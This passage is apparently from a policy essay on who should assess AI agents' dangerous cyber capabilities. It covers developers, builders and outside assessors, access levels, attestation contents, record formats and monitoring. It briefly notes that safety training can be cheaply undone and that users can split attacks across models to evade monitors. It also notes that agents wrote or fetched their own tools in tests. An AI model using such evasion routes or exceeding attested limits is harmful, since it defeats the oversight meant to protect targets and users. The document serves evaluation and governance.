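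The developer's motives are a harder problem. If a model gives out dangerous information, its developer can retrain it and avoid bad press, so the developer has a reason to test for this. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that the developer has no such reason to build the strongest attack agent it can, and is better off not knowing whether one would work. If the agent worked, the developer might be unable to stop others from building one like it, and would have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that people can use for hacking.

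Events since 2024 have weakened this argument for the largest companies. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. But both companies can still sell their models behind safeguards, so an unwelcome result harms them less than it would a developer that wants to publish its weights.

### The case for the builder

Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis supports having the builder retest. They argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can judge safety from the model alone, because the danger depends on how people use it. A phishing email reads like an ordinary office email, and the harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to. Similarly, a developer testing its model doesn't see the builder's scanner, the accounts the agent can use or the customers it works for.

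Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong at the level of the model, and that deciding which ones takes careful judgment. An inability claim is a good example, because a model that couldn't do something with any tools would be safe in that respect wherever people used it. But testers can only observe a model inside some setup, even if that is a bare chat window, so the evidence for the claim still depends on context.

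In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how large this dependence can be. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and built a pipeline around a small model with 1.2 billion parameters. The full pipeline found all nine. They then removed the handmade parts, which included a search for suspicious patterns and a stock of inputs for triggering the flaws. Without them, the model pointed to the right line for two flaws and triggered none. They conclude that the duty to assess should fall on whoever controls the system and can foresee what it will do. In their experiment, that is the person who built the scaffold.

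The nine-out-of-nine result is weak evidence about other software, as they acknowledge, because they had improved the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws. Conventional programs also did nearly all the work in the pipeline, and a frontier model would contribute much more. The argument about control has support elsewhere, however. Riegler and colleagues point to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the whole product, including components built by others. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar view from the design of agents. It treats the agent as a proxy for its designer's intent and the focal point of responsibility, because the scaffold receives whatever the model and the tools return and can accept or reject it.

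Many builders couldn't run a good test, though. A company on a paid interface usually has only the public version of the model, with refusals and filters, so a failed attack may show only that the safeguards worked. The company also wants to sell its product, which may bias its testing. And someone who builds an agent to attack people won't test it for anyone else's benefit. Riegler and colleagues accept this last point. Their proposed duty applies to people who publish or rely on capability figures, and they would keep restrictions on access to models as a defence against attackers.

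### The case for an outside assessor

Developers and builders both gain when a model is found to lack a dangerous capability, because they can then sell a product with fewer restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead the search for misuse. They add that third parties have interests too, and that until 2024 much of the evidence on language models and biological weapons came from groups with the same few funders. An assessor that needs a developer's permission to run its next test also has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

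METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that doesn't necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework, includes some protection against this. The developer promises not to take legal or technical action against assessors over their findings, and it can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

An independent assessor can still miss a capability without enough access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each adding to the one before it.

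| Level | Access to the model | Information about the system in use |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, a version without refusals, filters switched off, the model's written reasoning, versions from earlier in training | System prompt, permissions, tools and scaffolds |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the assessor's own data, control over how the model picks each token, the probabilities of its outputs | Private configurations of tools and data access, settings for running the model |
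| AL3 | The model's internal activity and training signals, fine-tuning towards any objective the assessor chooses | Architecture of the agent's scaffold |

Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could clearly offer AL2 today. Fine-tuning, which Clymer and colleagues' argument requires, is the most valuable part of AL2 for an inability claim.

At all three levels, assessors get at least 20 business days, which is appropriate for most tests under the EU's Code of Practice. With three weeks or less, assessors usually don't have time to build a scaffold for the task or to repeat tests that went wrong. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5.

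These levels suit a test of a new model better than a retest of an agent. An assessor learns how the scaffold works only at AL3, along with the model's internals, even though Charnock and colleagues note that scaffolding can greatly change how the same model performs. Someone retesting an agent needs the scaffold first. The scaffold often belongs to the agent's builder, so the assessor needs permission from both the builder and the model's developer. The assessor may get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests but no scaffold, or the scaffold but only the public model.

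METR's template also lists questions that a developer can answer without revealing much. Did the developer's staff spend at least a week of full-time work getting the best performance from the model on complex agent tasks? Could an outsider with a simple scaffold match the developer's best results? Does the model have capabilities that appear only with a tool or setting that the assessor lacks? If the last answer is yes, the assessor's failure to find a capability is very weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

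### Three cases

The arguments carry different weight depending on who builds the agent and who holds the weights.

| | A developer ships its own agent | A company builds on a paid interface | A person builds on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test? | The developer, with every version of the model and every tool | The company can test the agent with safeguards on. The developer can test the model without refusals but lacks the scaffold. | The person, and anyone else with the hardware and a copy of the scaffold |
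| Who can stop the deployment? | The developer | The company, or the developer by cutting off access | The person, or a cloud company if the model runs there |
| Who learns of new tools? | The developer | The company, and the developer if it looks at the requests | Only the person, unless they publish the agent |
| Which gap remains? | Nobody independent has checked the result. | Neither company can run the full test alone. | Nobody has to test, and nobody can recall the model. |

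When a developer ships its own agent, it has the access it needs to retest, and the only remaining problem is its conflict of interest. An outside assessor can address that for a major launch but is unlikely to hear about every small addition, so the developer also needs its own testing routine. Under METR's template, the developer runs light tests before giving a model new tools, and a full assessment when there is a material change in the model's abilities or in what it has the means to do.

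The company on a paid interface needs the developer's help. The developer could run the company's scaffold with the version without refusals on its own servers and return the scores. The company would have to trust the developer, a possible competitor, with its scaffold. If the company won't do that, it and the developer could both give an assessor access. The developer can also learn something about the agent from ordinary traffic. In the log-file example, the scaffold sent the model a description of the shell along with the question. A developer that hosts the model could check such descriptions automatically and notice when a vulnerability scanner appears in them.

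A developer that releases a model's weights loses control of the model, so Riegler and colleagues want it to do its elicitation before release. It should test with refusals removed, because Williams and colleagues report that people can undo a model's safety training at fairly low cost and keep most of its capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor it for misuse and report what they find. That rule would cover a cloud company but would be hard to enforce against someone running a model on a private machine.

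If an agent built on open weights causes harm, the victim may not be able to establish whose agent it was. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that, under current designs, responsibility for agents' actions can't be clearly attributed or enforced, and that the systems lack verifiable identity and reliable authentication. An attestation can't solve this, so the developer has to allow for it with a larger safety margin.

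### A workable division of the work

The following division is an inference from these arguments. None of the works discussed here proposes it as a whole.

- The developer tests a stated range of tools, scaffolds and budgets, without refusals, and publishes the range together with the result.
- A builder whose agent is inside that range relies on the developer's result.
- A builder whose agent is outside it retests the agent, or has the developer or an assessor do so, before anyone uses the agent.
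- An outside assessor checks the claims where an error would be worst, such as those about mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and models with open weights.

Riegler and colleagues partly support the first item. They want developers to publish capability figures as lower bounds, along with the conditions under which the figures were obtained. The range also resembles the limits that Williams and colleagues want developers to put in their licences.

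The developer and the builder need the same definition of "inside". Suppose the developer tested a scaffold with a set of tools *T*, a budget of *b* tokens and *k* submissions. The test result covers another agent with the same scaffold if all of that agent's tools are in *T* and it has no more than *b* tokens and *k* submissions. This rule can fail because an agent with fewer tools occasionally does better, so the safety margin has to be large enough to allow for that.

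The developer should publish the combinations it tested instead of separate lists of tools and scaffolds. If it tested one scaffold with a search engine and another with a scanner, a builder who joined the first scaffold to the scanner would find both on the lists, although nobody had tested them together. GPT-4 Turbo's results in Project Naptime showed that additions to a model can improve its performance much more together than alone.

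Most builders write at least some of their own scaffold, so they need an easy way to compare it with the developer's. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers provide or recommend benchmarks for modified models. A developer could publish its own agent's scores on a set of harmless practice tasks, and a builder whose agent scored clearly higher would know that the agent was outside the range. An agent with a similar score is inside the range only if the safety margin is also larger than the largest gain that is plausible given the scores. A builder whose agent can only look up orders can skip this comparison.

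This division gives builders a reason to claim they are inside the range, because a retest costs money. It also gives developers a reason to leave a powerful tool out of the range and let a partner add it. Williams and colleagues describe a similar loophole, in which a developer sets up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. To close this gap, the developer should have to include in the range any addition it knows its partners or large customers make.

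Williams and colleagues sketch how a law could reach the builders who matter most. It would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the builder either had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had another reason to think that the risk might now be unacceptable. The builder would have to register with the authority and show either that the developer's safety case still held or that new safeguards dealt with the risk. The paper's warning signs include significantly better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, which a new scaffold could produce, and heavy computation during the modification, which adding a scaffold would not require.

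Independent assessment loses much of its benefit if the company that wants a finding of inability chooses and pays the assessor. The customer or a regulator could choose the assessor instead. Under METR's template, a developer that looks for a qualified assessor and can't find one has to treat its own assessment as less certain and increase its safety margin.

### What the new attestation should record

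In the running example, the builder's agent is far outside the conditions of the old test, so it needs a retest. The table uses invented results to show what the new attestation might say.

| Item | Entry in the new attestation |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the practice network, the agent reads the protected file in fewer than 10% of runs under the conditions below. |
| Model version | The model's name, the date of the version and the developer's identifier for the exact weights |
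| Scaffold version | The builder's scaffold, version 3.2, with notes and a check of its own work |
| Tools and permissions | Shell, search engine and vulnerability scanner, each with its version. The agent could reach the practice network and stored copies of web pages and public software. |
| Token budget | 50 million per run |
| Attempts | 60 runs with up to five submissions each, no feedback on wrong answers and nothing carried over between runs |
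| Safeguards | Off in the test (no refusals, no filters), on in the product |
| Tasks | The practice network from the old attestation. The testers tuned the agent on 12 other networks. |
| Result | 0 successes in 60 runs, with a 95% upper bound of 4.9% per run. In 41 runs the agent entered the network but didn't find the file, and in 19 it never got in. No run reached the token limit. |
| Stronger version | With a public attack toolkit and 100 million tokens, 2 successes in 60 runs, with a 95% upper bound of 10.1% |
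| Grading | A program checked each submission against the file, and two people read the transcripts. |
| Tester | The assessor's name, who paid for the test and what access the assessor had |
| Date | Runs from 2 to 20 November 2026, signed on 27 November |
| End of validity | 27 May 2027, or earlier if one of the listed events occurs |

The new attestation is narrower than the old one, which said the model "cannot" break in. The assessor can't repeat that, because a stronger version of the agent got in twice. The upper bound for that version is also just above the 10% mark, so the test doesn't show that it stays below 10%. The new claim therefore covers the agent only as the builder deploys it, and holds only if users can't add the toolkit or raise the budget.

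The bound is for a single run. If a user can start five independent runs against the same target, the chance of at least one success could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(5/60), or about 22%. A customer with one network to protect should look at this figure, and the attestation should say how many runs the product allows.

An attestation about a weapons quiz or a laboratory plan should have a separate entry for who or what graded the answers and by what standard, because grading can completely change a result. In another experiment, Riegler and colleagues sent 225 attacks to each of two models to get harmful answers from them. A language model grading the answers rated Claude Sonnet 4 as compromised in 40% of the attacks, but a person who read those answers found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the rate fell only from 60.9% to 45.8%. One person read each answer once, so the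 exact rates are uncertain, but three automated graders with a published rubric also found GPT-4o much more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4.

A fixed end date is easy to check, but it can come too late. These events should end the attestation's validity at once:

- The developer changes the model, even if it keeps the name, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.
- The builder adds a tool or permission, changes how the scaffold plans or remembers, raises the budget or allows more attempts.
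- Somebody publishes a scaffold that raises the scores of similar models by more than a stated amount.
- The tester finds a fault that affected the result.
- The agent does something in use that the attestation says it can't do.

The builder will know about its own changes, but somebody has to watch for the others. The attestation should name that person and whoever can suspend the agent. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that people must settle and document such questions of foreseeability, authority and obligation before deploying an agent. If these questions are still open when an event occurs, the builder and the developer can each assume that the other is dealing with it.

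### Which record formats can hold it

Companies already exchange machine-readable records about software, and an attestation in a format they use for this would be easier to check and update than a PDF. CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for a bill of materials, which lists a product's components. In-toto is a format for signed statements about software. Each statement identifies its subject by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, and attaches information in a chosen layout. The table covers CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0, both from 2024, and in-toto's layout for test results.

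| Item | CycloneDX | SPDX | In-toto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, scaffold and tools, with versions | Yes | Yes | Yes, as subjects or as part of the test configuration |
| Token budget, attempts, safeguards | No field of their own | No field of their own | No field of their own |
| Results with bounds | Yes, including a confidence interval | A named metric and its value, but no separate bounds | Only passed, warned or failed, with lists of tests |
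| Tester | Yes, and whether it is a third party | The author of the record | The holder of the signing key |
| End date | Yes, for a piece of evidence | Yes, for a component | No |
| Events that end validity | No | No | No |

All three formats let users add their own information, so a builder could include everything from the new attestation. But two companies would probably name and define the missing items differently, so a customer's software couldn't compare their records. Evaluators and developers would first have to agree on names for the budget, the attempts, the state of the safeguards and the events that end validity. Later versions of the formats may fill some of these gaps, so a builder should check the current versions.

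In-toto's simple result is also easy to misread. In an inability test, "failed" could mean that the agent failed to break in, which is reassuring, or that it broke in and so failed the safety check.

When the model runs on the developer's servers, the builder can hash its own scaffold but has no access to the weights to hash them. It has to rely on the developer's version name, which may stay the same when the model changes. The developer could solve this without revealing the weights by publishing a signed identifier for each version and returning it with every response.

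For now, a practical arrangement is to list the components in CycloneDX or SPDX, record the test conditions and results in an in-toto statement with a custom layout, and link both to a report that people can read.

### When an agent finds new tools while running

A list of tools describes the agent only at the start of a run. An agent with a shell and a network connection can download a program or write its own, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did in earlier tests. If the rule that a new tool ends the attestation were taken literally, the attestation would end during the first long run.

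The attestation can instead set limits on what the agent can reach. It should state which machines and websites the agent can contact, whether it can install software or run its own code, which accounts and passwords it holds, and how much money it can spend. A program that the agent finds or writes within these limits doesn't end the attestation, as long as the agent had the same freedom in the test. This is why the assessor in the example supplied a copy of public software. The agent could look for useful programs there without touching real systems, as agents did in AISI's test in July 2026.

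An attestation is harder to write for an agent that keeps its tools from one run to the next. By its sixtieth run, the agent may have programs that it lacked in the first, so the runs are no longer independent and the upper bound doesn't apply. Testers can let such an agent work through a long series of practice tasks and then test it with everything it has collected. But the result covers only about as much experience as the agent had in the test, so the attestation should limit how much experience the agent can build up or require the builder to clear its collection regularly.

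*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that approving an agent once isn't enough and that somebody has to reassess it as it operates. It also notes that one company's agent may call another's as a tool, and that commercial secrecy can keep the two companies from testing how their agents work together. An attestation could exclude such calls until somebody has tested the two agents together.

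Monitoring can show when an agent leaves its attested conditions. The builder's scaffold can record every command, every program the agent installs and every new address it contacts, and pause the agent when any of these is outside the limits. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes requiring whoever controls this recording to keep tamper-evident logs of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. It also argues that asking the user for permission once, during setup, does little when an agent keeps acting over a long period.

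The developer sees less of each agent but can compare many of them. It can count the tokens and attempts that a builder's agent uses and check whether they fall within the range it tested. It can also look for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to find misuse afterwards, from the hundreds of queries an account may have made, than to judge each query as it arrives. But in 2024 they found no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it.

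Reviewing logs afterwards may be too slow for cyberattacks, since GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed less than a day on AISI's hardened network. As METR's template notes, a user can also split an attack into harmless-looking pieces and send them to several models, so no single developer sees the whole attack. Williams and colleagues also worry that strict duties would lead developers to store private conversations for long periods.

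Monitoring also can't replace the retest, because if the logs from six months of use contain no attack, the most likely reason is that nobody asked the agent to carry one out.
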